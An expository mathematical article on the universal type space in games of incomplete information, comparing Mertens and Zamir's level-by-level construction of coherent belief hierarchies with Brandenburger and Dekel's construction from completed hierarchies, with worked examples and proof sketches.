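# Two ways to build the universal type space: coherency at every level or after the whole hierarchy

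## Belief hierarchies, types and the coherency requirement

In a game of incomplete information, at least one player doesn't know some basic fact about the situation, such as a rival's costs or what a painting is worth to the other bidders. That player has to act on beliefs about the facts. The other players do the same, so their beliefs matter too, as do their beliefs about everyone else's beliefs. The universal type space is a mathematical object that contains every consistent combination of such beliefs. Because it exists, economists can analyse a situation in a much smaller model, knowing that the analysis would carry over unchanged to the full space.

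There are two classic ways to build the universal type space. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, built it up one order of belief at a time. Brandenburger and Dekel (1993), in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, began with complete infinite sequences of beliefs and then discarded the unsuitable ones. Both papers address a question that an earlier, very successful shortcut had left open.

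### The regress and Harsanyi's way round it

The shortcut came from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) blamed the slow progress of the theory on an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations". Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The price the first firm should charge depends on what it believes the second firm's payoffs are. It also depends on what the first firm thinks the second believes about the first firm's payoffs, because that belief will affect the second firm's price. The same reasoning applies to the second firm, and a careful player could not stop at any order. Adding players increases the number of expectations at each order. With n players, each has to form n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, which is 4 and 16 in a five-player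 game.

Harsanyi thought the regress could be modeled mathematically, since Robert Aumann had shown how to define probability distributions over probability distributions properly, but he expected any such model to be "extremely complicated and cumbersome". Heifetz and Samet describe a more specific obstacle in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1998). To compute an expected payoff, a player needs a single probability measure to integrate against, and an infinite list of beliefs does not supply one.

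Harsanyi's solution was to combine everything private about a player into a single object, the player's type. In the pricing example, a firm's type fixes its costs, its financial resources and its information about the rival. One can imagine that chance draws each firm from a population of firms of many types, that each firm learns its own type but not the other's, and that both know the probabilities of the draw. This gives a game that starts with a chance move, which standard game theory can analyze. Higher-order beliefs don't have to be written down because the types already imply them. A firm's type comes with probabilities for the rival's types, and each of those comes with probabilities for the first firm's types, so the firm also has a belief about what the rival believes.

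For most of the paper, Harsanyi assumes that all the players' probabilities derive from one common distribution, and he calls such probabilities "consistent". Later authors often use the same word to mean that the different orders of one player's beliefs agree with each other, which does not require a common distribution. To avoid confusion, Heifetz and Samet (1999) use "coherent" for this second property in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*.

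### Beliefs of every order

Let there be two players, Ann and Bob, and a set S of states of nature, each state being one possible setting of the basic facts. Write Δ(X) for the set of probability measures on a set X. Ann's belief of order 1 is a probability measure on S. Her belief of order 2 is a joint belief about S and Bob's belief of order 1, and her belief of order 3 is a joint belief about S and Bob's beliefs of orders 1 and 2. In symbols, put

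X_0 = S,  X_1 = X_0 × Δ(X_0),  X_2 = X_1 × Δ(X_1),  and so on.

A belief of order n is a member of Δ(X_(n−1)), and a belief hierarchy is one player's infinite sequence (μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, …) of beliefs of all orders.

Suppose that S = {0, 1} and that the two states are equally likely. Bob sees a signal that matches the state with probability 0.8, and Ann sees no signal. Both know this setup. Ann's first-order belief gives state 1 probability 1/2. By Bayes' rule, Bob's gives state 1 probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after a signal of 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after a signal of 0. Ann does not know which signal Bob saw, so her second-order belief assigns positive probability to four pairs, each consisting of a state and a first-order belief of Bob's.

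| | Bob gives state 1 probability 0.8 | Bob gives state 1 probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| State 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

It matters that this is a joint belief. If all four entries were 0.25, Ann would still think the two states equally likely and Bob equally likely to be at 0.8 or at 0.2. But she would regard Bob's opinion as uninformative about the state, since state 1 would have probability 1/2 whichever opinion he held. Harsanyi's sketch of the regress, in which each order concerns only the opponent's preceding order, cannot express that difference. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives a further reason for joint beliefs when the uncertainty is about what Bob will do. Expressing Ann's belief that Bob is rational requires pairing each action she expects from him with a belief of his that would justify it, and separate beliefs about his actions and about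 his beliefs do not specify that pairing.

In Harsanyi's sketch every order is about a different object, so no two orders can conflict. With joint beliefs, the state of nature appears again at every order, so Ann's second-order belief includes a belief about S, which should match her first-order belief. Adding up the entries in each row of the table gives this belief about S, called the marginal of her second-order belief on S. A marginal consists of the probabilities that a joint belief gives to some of its coordinates when one ignores the others. For state 1 the marginal is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which matches her first-order belief.

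Now change the entries.

| | Bob gives state 1 probability 0.8 | Bob gives state 1 probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| State 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The numbers still sum to one, so this is a probability measure on X_1. But its marginal gives state 1 probability 0.7, while Ann's first-order belief is still 0.5. If she is offered a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar in state 1, she should refuse it according to her first-order belief but buy it according to her second-order belief. The hierarchy doesn't determine which of the two is her actual belief about the state.

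Coherency rules this out. A hierarchy is coherent if each belief in it has the preceding belief as its marginal:

the marginal of μ_n on X_(n−2) is μ_(n−1), for every n ≥ 2.

For n = 2, this is the check just made on Ann. For n = 3, it checks whether her second-order and third-order beliefs give the same joint distribution over the state and Bob's first-order belief. As Siniscalchi remarks, most members of the set of all hierarchies fail the check for some n, since the definition of that set allows the belief at each order to be chosen independently of the others.

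### From a type to a hierarchy

A type structure is Harsanyi's idea without the populations and the common distribution. It consists of a set T_A of types for Ann, a set T_B of types for Bob, and two maps, β_A from T_A to Δ(S × T_B) and β_B from T_B to Δ(S × T_A). These maps give each type a belief over S and the other player's types. They don't include beliefs about a player's own type, because each player knows it.

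The signal example needs three types. Ann has a single type a, and Bob has type b1 if he saw signal 1 and type b0 if he saw signal 0. Type a assigns probability 0.4 to (1, b1), 0.1 to (0, b1), 0.1 to (1, b0) and 0.4 to (0, b0). Type b1 assigns 0.8 to (1, a) and 0.2 to (0, a), and type b0 assigns 0.2 to (1, a) and 0.8 to (0, a). These probabilities are enough to determine an infinite belief hierarchy for each of the three types.

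We can recover them one order at a time. Ignoring the types in each belief leaves the first-order beliefs, which are 1/2 for a, 0.8 for b1 and 0.2 for b0. Replacing each type with its first-order belief then gives the second-order beliefs. Ann's 0.4 on (1, b1) becomes 0.4 on "state 1, and Bob at 0.8", and her other three masses give the rest of the first table above. Bob's type b1 puts 0.8 on "state 1, and Ann at 1/2" and 0.2 on "state 0, and Ann at 1/2". Replacing each type with its first two orders of belief gives the third-order beliefs, and higher orders follow in the same way.

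The general recipe has the same two steps, and *When Do Types Induce the Same Belief Hierarchy?* (2016) sets it out for any finite number of players. For a type t of Ann, her first-order belief assigns to each set E of states the probability that β_A(t) assigns to E × T_B. Her belief of order n + 1 assigns to each event E the probability that β_A(t) assigns to the set of pairs (s, b) for which the state s, together with type b's beliefs of orders 1 to n, is in E.

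Every hierarchy built by this recipe is coherent. Let F be an event about the state and Bob's beliefs of orders 1 to n − 1. Ann's beliefs of orders n and n + 1 each assign F the probability that β_A(t) gives to the set of pairs (s, b) that satisfy F. Bob's belief of order n does not affect whether a pair satisfies F, so the set is the same in both cases and the two orders agree. Therefore, no type in any structure could produce the incoherent table with 0.7 in it. Since Bob's types go through the same recipe, each type of Ann is also certain that Bob is coherent.

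A hierarchy over S records everything a player believes about S and about others' beliefs, but a type may contain more information. Different types can therefore yield the same hierarchy, and the difference between them can affect play. Manea's MIT lecture notes, *Bayesian Games*, give an example with two equally likely states. One structure has a single type for each player. Another has two types for each player, and all four types assign probability 1/2 to each state, so their hierarchies are the same as those in the smaller structure. Player 1 chooses between a safe action that yields 0.6 and a risky one that yields 1 if player 2's action matches the state and 0 otherwise. In the smaller structure, the risky action yields 1/2 on average whatever player 2 does, so player 1 chooses the safe one. In the larger structure, player 2's types are correlated with the state, so the risky action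 can yield 2/3 on average, and player 1 chooses it in some equilibria.

### From hierarchies back to types

Unfolding a type into a belief hierarchy is easy, but the converse is hard. In *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems*, Guarino (2017) separates two questions that Harsanyi left open: whether one can construct a type from the infinite regress of beliefs, and whether there is a type structure that contains all the beliefs players could have about S and about each other. If some sensible hierarchy belonged to no type, an economist who wrote down a type structure would be making an assumption about the players' beliefs, perhaps without noticing.

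Mertens and Zamir answered yes to both, but a group around Werner Böge in Heidelberg had done so earlier. Siniscalchi credits the first constructions to Armbruster and Böge's *Bayesian Game Theory* (1979), Böge and Eisele's *On solutions of Bayesian games* (1979), and Mertens and Zamir. Tan and Werlang's *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games* (1988) credits the same three papers with the central theorem, which states that coherent hierarchies correspond one to one, and continuously in both directions, to beliefs over the basic facts and the other players' coherent hierarchies. Böge and Eisele call their version of the space the "system of complete reflections" and cite Heidelberg work that goes back to 1971.

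Mertens and Zamir mention the work of Böge and colleagues in their introduction and explain how it differs from their own, so Guarino's claim that the earlier papers went unnoticed at the time cannot be quite right. The Heidelberg group mainly wanted to find equilibrium points, so it counted the players' choices of strategy among the uncertain facts, whereas Mertens and Zamir think of S as a list of possible strategy sets and payoff functions. The difference matters little for the construction itself, as long as S has the right topological properties.

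### The mathematical tools

Those properties are compactness for Mertens and Zamir and being Polish for Brandenburger and Dekel. A space is compact if any collection of open sets that covers it contains a finite collection that also covers it. A set on the number line is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, so the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints is compact but the whole line is not. A space is Polish if its topology comes from a distance with no missing limit points and some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line qualifies, with the fractions as the countable set, and so does any finite set. Neither condition implies the other, since the line is Polish but not compact, and some very large product spaces are compact but not Polish. Mertens and Zamir argue that compactness is a mild restriction in practice, because if the action sets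 and the underlying parameters are compact and utilities lie between 0 and 1, the set of all possible games is also compact.

Both constructions apply Δ repeatedly, so they need a notion of closeness for beliefs. Even in the signal example, Δ(S) is an interval, with one point for each probability of state 1, and a second-order belief is a distribution over two copies of that interval. In the weak topology, a sequence of measures converges to μ when the average of every bounded continuous function under those measures converges to its average under μ. Suppose Ann is certain that the state is 1 and that Bob gives it probability 1 − 1/n. As n grows, her second-order belief converges to certainty that Bob is certain of state 1, although at every n she assigns probability zero to Bob being certain. With this topology, Δ(X) is compact when X is compact and Polish when X is Polish, and countable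 products also preserve both properties. Therefore, if X_0 is compact or Polish, so are X_1, X_2 and every later space.

The third tool, Kolmogorov's extension theorem, turns a list of beliefs into one belief. Oyama (2015) states the form needed here in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, lecture slides on Brandenburger and Dekel's paper. Let Z_0, Z_1, Z_2, … be Polish spaces, and let δ_1 be a probability measure on Z_0, δ_2 on Z_0 × Z_1, δ_3 on Z_0 × Z_1 × Z_2, and so on, where each measure after the first has the preceding one as its marginal. Then exactly one probability measure on the infinite product Z_0 × Z_1 × Z_2 × … has all of them as its marginals. For example, consistent probabilities for the first n tosses of a coin, given for every n, also determine the probability of events that no finite number of tosses can decide, such as heads turning up infinitely often.

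For Ann, let Z_0 be S and let Z_n be the set of Bob's possible beliefs of order n. The condition on the marginals is then the same as coherency. So a coherent hierarchy of Ann's is equivalent to a single probability measure over S and Bob's complete hierarchies. Ann needs this measure to calculate her expected payoffs, and it is very nearly what Harsanyi meant by a type.

The theorem depends on the topology. Finite-level measures determine the probability of every event about finitely many orders, but a shrinking sequence of such events might keep a probability above 0.1 at every step and still have no point in common. This is impossible under a countably additive measure on the product. It cannot happen with the measures used in both constructions, because compact sets approximate events from inside, and a shrinking sequence of nonempty compact sets always has a point in common. Heifetz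 and Samet found a coherent hierarchy, over a space without such a topology, for which no single measure on the product agrees with every level.

### Two orders of construction

The two constructions differ in when they remove incoherent beliefs. Mertens and Zamir work bottom-up and remove them at every level. Before forming beliefs of the next order, they keep only beliefs that agree with the preceding order and assign probability one to the other players' surviving beliefs. They form infinite sequences only at the end. If Ann's first-order belief is 0.5 but her second-order belief has a marginal of 0.7, the pair is removed immediately, so Bob's third-order belief must give it probability zero. Brandenburger and Dekel work top-down. They start with all infinite hierarchies, so Bob may at first think that Ann holds that pair of beliefs. They then remove the incoherent hierarchies, then the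 hierarchies of players who are not certain that the other is coherent, and so on indefinitely.

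## Imposing coherency at every level: the construction of Mertens and Zamir

Mertens and Zamir build a chain of spaces Y_0, Y_1, Y_2, …, in which each point of Y_k describes the state of nature and every player's beliefs up to order k. The chain starts with Y_0 = S, which they assume to be compact. At each step they add one more belief for each player and immediately discard any point where a player's new belief contradicts an earlier one.

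### The spaces Y_k

The first step discards nothing, because there are no earlier beliefs to contradict. Y_1 is the set of all combinations of a state and a first-order belief for each of the n players, or S × [Δ(S)]^n. For Ann and Bob with S = {0, 1}, it consists of two unit squares, one for each state, with Ann's probability for state 1 on one axis and Bob's on the other. The signal example uses only four of these points, two in each square, where Ann's probability is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.8 or 0.2.

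For k ≥ 2, Y_k is the set of points in Y_(k−1) × [Δ(Y_(k−1))]^n that satisfy two conditions for every player:

(a) the player's new belief has the player's previous belief as its marginal on Y_(k−2);

(b) the player's new belief gives probability one to the player's own previous belief.

Condition (a), the coherency requirement, keeps Ann's conflicting beliefs of 0.5 and 0.7 out of Y_2. Mertens and Zamir need no separate condition to make Bob certain that Ann is coherent, because his next belief is about a space that already excludes the incoherent combinations. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) makes this explicit in a recursive definition, under which a belief is "hereditarily coherent" if it gives probability one to coherent sequences of hereditarily coherent beliefs.

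Condition (b) is necessary because Y_(k−1) contains Ann's own beliefs as well as Bob's, so her new belief is partly about her own beliefs. Suppose her first-order belief is 0.5, and her second-order belief gives probability 1/2 to "state 1, and Ann's first-order belief is 0.9" and 1/2 to "state 0, and Ann's first-order belief is 0.1". This satisfies condition (a), since the marginal on the state is 0.5, but condition (b) excludes it because Ann would be unsure of her own first-order belief, and wrong about it in either case.

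Mertens and Zamir accept this complication because they want each point of the final space to be a complete state of the world, including everybody's beliefs, and they want all players to have beliefs about the same space. An event such as "Ann and Bob both think state 1 more likely than not" is then a subset of that space, and every player assigns it a probability. Many later authors leave out players' beliefs about themselves. De Vito (2023), in *Complete conditional type structures*, treats players' certainty of their own types as an implicit assumption and calls it innocuous.

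If a sequence of points satisfies both conditions and converges, its limit also satisfies them. Each Y_k is therefore a closed subset of a compact space, and so is compact.

### Why no point is a dead end

Mertens and Zamir's Proposition 2.10 shows that every point of Y_k extends to a point of Y_(k+1). This needs proof because the construction discards points at every level, so the next beliefs have to fit into a space that has already lost many of its points. Without the proposition, a point might satisfy all the conditions up to order k and still have no extension, and Y_k would then contain descriptions that belong to no infinite hierarchy.

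In the signal example, Ann's first-order belief is 0.5, and extending it means adding a second-order belief. The table gives three candidates, and in each she is certain that her own first-order belief is 0.5.

| | Bob saw the signal | Bob is certain of the true state | Bob is at 0.3 in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.4 on Bob at 0.8, 0.1 on Bob at 0.2 | 0.5 on Bob at 1 | 0.5 on Bob at 0.3 |
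| State 0 | 0.1 on Bob at 0.8, 0.4 on Bob at 0.2 | 0.5 on Bob at 0 | 0.5 on Bob at 0.3 |

The probabilities for each state add up to 0.5 in every column, so all three candidates satisfy both conditions. More than one extension therefore exists here. Ann's first-order belief does not restrict what she thinks Bob believes.

With finitely many points, we can simply choose, for each point that Ann considers possible, a belief for Bob that is allowed there, and assign the point's probability to the pair consisting of the point and that belief. With infinitely many points, choices made separately may be too irregular to define a measure. Mertens and Zamir avoid these choices by using a general lemma, their Lemma 2.12. Let A and B be compact spaces, let D be a compact subset of A × B (the allowed pairs), and let q be a probability measure on A. Then some probability measure on D has q as its marginal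 if and only if q gives probability one to the set of points of A that occur in at least one allowed pair.

One direction is immediate, since a measure on D gives no probability to points of A without an allowed partner. The proof of the other direction starts with the continuous functions on D that depend only on the A-coordinate. Their averages under q are known and form a linear functional of norm 1, which means that no function's average exceeds its largest absolute value. The Hahn-Banach theorem extends this functional to all continuous functions on D without raising the norm. Since the norm is still 1 and the constant function 1 still has average 1, no non-negative function has a negative average. By the Riesz representation theorem, the extended functional gives the averages under some probability measure p on D. Functions of the A-coordinate have the same averages under p as under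 q, so q is the marginal of p on A.

The proposition follows by induction. Every state in Y_0 extends to Y_1 because Y_1 allows all combinations of beliefs. Now suppose that every point of Y_(k−1) extends to Y_k, and take a point y of Y_k at which Ann's latest belief is μ_k. She needs a belief on Y_k that has μ_k as its marginal and gives probability one to her holding μ_k. By the lemma, we only need to check that each point y′ in the support of μ_k can be combined with μ_k for Ann and some belief for Bob to give a point of Y_k.

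By the induction hypothesis, y′ has an extension (y′, μ′, ν′) in Y_k, where μ′ is Ann's new belief and ν′ is Bob's. We replace μ′ with μ_k. Bob's ν′ still satisfies both conditions, because they depend only on ν′ and Bob's own earlier beliefs. Ann's μ_k satisfies them too. Condition (b) made her certain of her previous belief, so that belief is the same at y′ as at y, where μ_k already satisfied both conditions. The point (y′, μ_k, ν′) therefore belongs to Y_k, and the lemma gives Ann's next belief. The same argument gives Bob's.

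The Hahn-Banach theorem proves that an extension exists but doesn't construct one. De Vito (2010), in *Three Essays on Epistemic Game Theory*, gives an explicit rule, which generalizes a technique of Heifetz and does not need compactness. At the second order, the rule yields the middle column of the table, where Bob is certain of the true state. At the third order, it gives Bob a second-order belief of the same kind, so Ann thinks that in state 1 Bob is certain of state 1 and certain that she is too. Ann actually assigns state 1 probability 0.5, so she thinks Bob is mistaken about her. Her beliefs are still coherent, because coherency only requires a player's own beliefs to agree with one another.

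### From infinite sequences to types

The space Y is the set of infinite sequences (y_0, y_1, y_2, …) in which each y_k belongs to Y_k and extends the point before it. Y is the projective limit of the chain, and it is compact. Every point of every Y_k can be extended to a point of Y_{k+1}, so it is the beginning of at least one sequence in Y.

A point of Y contains an infinite list of beliefs for Ann: μ_1 on Y_0, μ_2 on Y_1, μ_3 on Y_2 and so on. These beliefs combine into one measure on Y. If a continuous function depends only on coordinates up to some order K, then by condition (a) its average is the same under every μ_k with k > K. By the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, such functions come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on Y, so their averages determine the averages of all the others. The Riesz theorem then gives exactly one probability measure on Y with those averages. The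 complete list therefore determines Ann's belief on Y, even though her beliefs up to any finite order leave the next one open. For Polish spaces, Kolmogorov's theorem is used for this step.

Mertens and Zamir call this measure Ann's type. The set of possible types, T, is the same for every player, and it satisfies two equations:

Y = S × T^n,  T = Δ(S × T^(n−1)).

The first equation holds because each point of Y gives a state of nature and one type per player, and any state of nature combines with any types to give a point of Y. The second part follows because conditions (a) and (b) restrict each player's sequence of beliefs separately. Y therefore includes states of the world in which the state of nature is 0, Ann is certain that it is 1, and Bob is certain that Ann is certain that it is 0.

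The second equation takes more work, because a type is a measure on the whole of Y, which includes the player's own type. Ann is certain of her own type because condition (b) holds at every order, so her belief about S and the other players' types determines her type. It remains to show that every measure μ on S × T^(n−1) belongs to some type. Let Ann's first-order belief be the marginal of μ on S. At each later order, let her belief about the state and the others' lower-order beliefs be the corresponding marginal of μ, and let her be certain of her own lower-order beliefs. This sequence satisfies (a) and (b), so it defines a type whose belief about the state and the others' types is μ.

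For two players, the second equation becomes T = Δ(S × T). A type is a belief about the state and the other player's type, as in Harsanyi's work, but Mertens and Zamir construct the set of types from S. They also prove that Y contains a copy of every non-redundant model of this kind and is minimal among the spaces that do.

Both equations hold up to a homeomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. Continuity is with respect to the product topology, in which a sequence of hierarchies converges if the beliefs converge at each order, however slowly at high orders. Hellwig (2016), in *A Homeomorphism Theorem for the Universal Type Space*, studies the same correspondence under the uniform weak topology.

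### Which probability measures count

The construction relies on Δ(X) being compact whenever X is compact. The 1985 article needs a correction here, because Mertens and Zamir write of "the compact space of probability measures on X" without restricting the measures. De Vito points out in a thesis that the claim fails for general Borel probability measures, which are defined on all sets built from open sets by countable set operations. It holds for Radon measures, for which the measure of any measurable set can be approximated by the measures of compact sets inside it. A counterexample by Dieudonné shows that a Borel probability measure on a compact space need not be Radon.

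In Dieudonné's example, every continuous function has the same average under his measure as under a point mass, so the weak topology cannot separate these two different measures. Defining Δ(X) as the set of Radon probability measures on X solves this problem. Mertens and Zamir's proofs barely change, because the measures they obtain from the Riesz theorem can be taken to be Radon.

The correction makes no difference in many applications, including those where S is finite or a compact metric space, because every Borel probability measure on a Polish space is Radon. It can matter for the large spaces of utility functions that Mertens and Zamir use to motivate their compactness assumption, because the topology of such a space does not come from a metric if there are uncountably many outcomes. Heifetz's *The bayesian formulation of incomplete information* (1993) showed that, with Radon measures,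 S need not be compact and can be any Hausdorff space, meaning one in which any two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods.

### Restrictions stated at a finite level

Economists seldom need the whole of Y. A model of an auction, for example, might assume that each bidder knows what the painting is worth to her, that the others are certain she knows it, and so on. A belief-closed subspace captures such assumptions. It is a closed subset C of Y such that, at every point of C, every player assigns probability one to C. The players then have common certainty, at every point of C, of whatever property defines C.

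Checking this directly would mean checking infinitely many orders of belief, but the level-by-level construction makes that unnecessary. Suppose the economist states a restriction only up to order K, as a chain of compact sets R_0, R_1, …, R_K with R_0 inside S and each later set inside the space of beliefs about the one before. The chain must satisfy (a) and (b), and every point of each set must extend to a point of the next. Also, if a player holds a belief at some point of R_k, that belief must give probability one to the set of points of R_(k−1) at which R_k allows the player to hold it. Mertens and Zamir prove, as their Property 6, that some belief-closed subspace of Y then has exactly these sets as its first levels. The proof adds all permitted extensions at each further order and takes the limit, much as in the construction of Y.

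The further condition excludes restrictions that an outside observer could believe about the players but the players themselves could not. Let S = {0, 1}, and suppose the economist requires Bob always to be certain of the wrong state. Bob can then be certain of state 1 only when the state is 0. For the restriction to be commonly certain, he would have to be certain that he is in such a situation, and therefore that the state is 0. No coherent belief can make him certain of both states.

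Private information satisfies the condition. Mertens and Zamir let h_i(s) be what player i learns when the state of nature is s, such as her own utility function. They put R_0 = S and let R_1 contain each combination of a state s and first-order beliefs in which every player i gives probability one to the states where h_i equals h_i(s). For example, a bidder who values the painting at 300 dollars gives probability one to the states in which her value is 300 dollars. These two levels are enough if R_1 is compact, which it is when the functions h_i are continuous. By Property 6, there is then a belief-closed subspace in which all players know their private information and this is commonly certain.

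In the signal example, the result depends on the order of beliefs at which one states a restriction. If one specifies only first-order beliefs, with Ann at 0.5 and Bob at 0.8 or 0.2 in either state, the subspace still contains many second-order beliefs for Ann, including one under which Bob's opinion is unrelated to the state. If one also fixes her second-order belief as the first column of the earlier table, all higher orders follow. Bob is certain that Ann is at 0.5, so each of his first-order beliefs allows only one second-order belief. This leaves four points at the second level, and every later belief assigns the same probabilities to these points. The subspace therefore has four elements, one for each combination of the state and Bob's signal.

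### Finite approximations and behaviour in games

Most applied models have finitely many types, as the signal example does, whereas Y is infinite even when S has only two elements. Mertens and Zamir justify the use of finite models with an approximation theorem, Theorem 3.1. For every closed belief-closed subspace C of Y and every finite open cover of Y, there is a finite belief-closed subspace C* such that the sets in the cover that meet C* cover C, and those that meet C cover C*. Since the sets in the cover can be arbitrarily small, C* can be arbitrarily close to C.

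The proof works by rounding. Mertens and Zamir divide S and each player's set of types into finitely many small pieces and choose a representative of each piece. They then give each representative type a new belief, which assigns to each representative point the probability that the type's original belief gave to all the points that round to it. This produces a finite model, but rounding the types also changes what players believe about one another, so Mertens and Zamir have to show that the errors stay small. They do this by induction on the order of belief. If rounding changes beliefs up to order k only slightly, a sufficiently fine division also keeps the change at order k + 1 small. Finitely many orders are enough, because every nonempty open set in the product topology contains a nonempty open set that restricts only finitely many orders.

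Mertens and Zamir put the conclusion more strongly in the article's abstract, where they write that every game of this kind can be approximated by a game with finitely many states of the world. They prove this for beliefs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) show in *Topologies on types* that closeness in the product topology does not guarantee that the players of the approximating game behave similarly.

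Their example is a version of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game. Ann and Bob each decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests gets 1 if the state is 1 and the other player also invests, and −2 otherwise. Ann learns the state, and in state 1 her computer sends Bob a message. The computers automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations. Each message has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Suppose state 0 also has probability 0.1.

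In state 0, Ann does not invest. If Bob receives no message, either the state is 0, with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.53, or Ann's message was lost, with probability 0.47. Even if Ann invests when her message is lost, Bob's expected payoff from investing is at most 0.47 − 2 × 0.53 ≈ −0.58, so he does not invest. Now suppose Ann has sent one message and received no confirmation. She believes with probability 0.53 that her message was lost, in which case Bob does not invest, so the same calculation applies to her. The argument repeats for any number of messages, so neither player ever invests.

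By contrast, a type of Ann for whom it is commonly certain that the state is 1 can reasonably invest, because she can expect Bob to invest, and Bob can expect the same of her. Yet after ten messages, Ann's beliefs agree with those of this type at the first 19 orders. As the number of messages grows, her hierarchy converges to that type's hierarchy in the product topology, but the loss from investing stays at about 0.58 and is zero only in the limit. Dekel and colleagues cite a result by Yildiz, based on an argument by Weinstein and Yildiz, that such discontinuities are widespread. Whenever a type has several rationalizable actions (those that survive repeated elimination of actions that are never a best response), some sequence of types with only one rationalizable action each converges to that type.

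The mail game shows that the product topology is too coarse to measure similarity of behaviour, not that finite models are inadequate, since its limiting type belongs to a finite model and the types that approach it do not. Dekel and colleagues therefore define a "strategic topology". For each type, game and action, they find the smallest loss that players would have to tolerate for the action to be rationalizable. Types converge if these losses converge for every action in every game with finitely many actions and payoffs within a fixed bound.

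Finite types are dense in this topology too, so for every type there are finite types whose behaviour comes arbitrarily close to its own in each game. To prove this, Dekel and colleagues take a finite list of games that approximates all games with a given number of actions. They then group types whose tolerated losses in those games are nearly the same, rather than types with similar beliefs. The density result preserves the practical point of Mertens and Zamir's theorem, but if the number of actions is unbounded, there may be no sequence of finite types that works equally well for all games at once.

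The result also fails for finite types with a common prior, the single distribution from which Harsanyi derived all the players' probabilities. Mertens and Zamir had already shown that beliefs can lack a common prior even when each player has only two types. Lipman later proved that finite types with a common prior are dense in the product topology, but Dekel and colleagues use a betting game to show that they are not dense in the strategic topology. If both players agree to trade, Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 2 in state L, while Ann loses 2 and Bob gains 1 in state R. A player who offers to trade alone loses 2, and a player who refuses gets 0.

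If it is commonly certain that Ann is certain of L and Bob is certain of R, both can rationally agree to trade. With a common prior, trading cannot be even close to rational for both. Ann's expected loss from trading is at most 1/4 only if she gives L a probability of at least 7/12, since 7/12 − 2 × 5/12 = −1/4. Bob must likewise give R at least 7/12. Averaged over the types who trade, a common prior would have to give both L and R a probability of at least 7/12, which is impossible. An economist who replaces a general belief space with a finite model and a common prior can therefore match the players' beliefs to any finite order and still rule out trades that the original players would make.

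## Imposing coherency on completed hierarchies: the construction of Brandenburger and Dekel

Brandenburger and Dekel describe their way of building Harsanyi's types as an "elementary construction" that complements the one by Mertens and Zamir. They impose coherency only on completed hierarchies, and the construction consists of two propositions with short proofs.

### The space of all hierarchies

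There are two players, and S is Polish. As before, X_0 = S and X_n = X_(n−1) × Δ(X_(n−1)). Written out in full,

X_n = S × Δ(X_0) × Δ(X_1) × … × Δ(X_(n−1)).

A point of X_n consists of a state and Bob's beliefs of orders 1 to n, and Ann's belief of order n + 1 is a measure on X_n. Bob's beliefs about Ann have the same form, so the same spaces work for both players. Since X_n contains nothing about Ann's own beliefs, the construction doesn't need a counterpart to Mertens and Zamir's condition (b), which made players certain of their own beliefs.

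The set of all hierarchies is

H_0 = Δ(X_0) × Δ(X_1) × Δ(X_2) × …

The only requirement for membership in H_0 is one belief at each order. If S = {0, 1}, for example, H_0 includes a player who assigns state 1 probability 0.5 at order 1, 0.7 at order 2 and 0.1 at every later order. H_0 is Polish because S is.

Mertens and Zamir had to prove that every point of Y_k extends to the next level, which they did with the Hahn-Banach theorem. Brandenburger and Dekel avoid this step, as Heifetz pointed out in *The bayesian formulation of incomplete information*. Extending a belief is trivial in an unrestricted product. Suppose Ann's beliefs up to order n are coherent. She can extend them by being certain that Bob holds an arbitrary belief ν of order n, whatever the state and his lower-order beliefs. Her new belief of order n + 1 has her previous belief as its marginal, so her beliefs are still coherent.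 The belief ν will usually contradict Bob's lower-order beliefs, but no condition yet rules this out.

### A coherent hierarchy as a single belief

The set H_1 of coherent hierarchies is a closed subset of H_0. Marginals vary continuously with the measures they come from, so if a sequence of coherent hierarchies converges at every order, its limit is also coherent.

Proposition 1 states that there is a homeomorphism f from H_1 onto Δ(S × H_0). The spaces X_0, X_1, X_2, … are the initial segments of the product S × H_0, so Kolmogorov's theorem applies as before. The map f sends each of Ann's coherent hierarchies to the unique measure on S × H_0 that has all her beliefs as marginals.

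Going from a measure back to a hierarchy is easier. Any measure on S × H_0 has marginals on X_0, X_1, X_2 and so on. These form a coherent hierarchy, because taking the marginal on a short segment directly gives the same result as first taking the marginal on a longer one. Every measure on S × H_0 therefore comes from exactly one coherent hierarchy.

It remains to check continuity. The map from measures to hierarchies is continuous because taking marginals is. For the other direction, suppose a sequence of coherent hierarchies converges at every order. The corresponding measures on S × H_0 converge weakly if, for every open set G, the liminf of their probabilities of G is at least the limit measure's probability of G. Heifetz's proof, which covers all Hausdorff spaces, reduces this to finitely many orders. Every open G is the union of an increasing sequence of open sets V_1, V_2, …, where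 V_k restricts only finitely many coordinates. Under the limit measure, some V_k has almost the same probability as G. Convergence at a finite order ensures that the measures' probabilities of V_k eventually fall at most slightly below the limit measure's probability of V_k. Since G contains V_k, their probabilities of G also eventually fall at most slightly below the limit measure's probability of G.

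The measure f gives Ann a probability for events that involve all orders at once, such as Bob being coherent, which requires his beliefs of orders n and n + 1 to agree for every n. Ann's belief of order n + 1 determines the probability that Bob's first n orders agree, and the probability that he is coherent is the limit of these probabilities as n grows.

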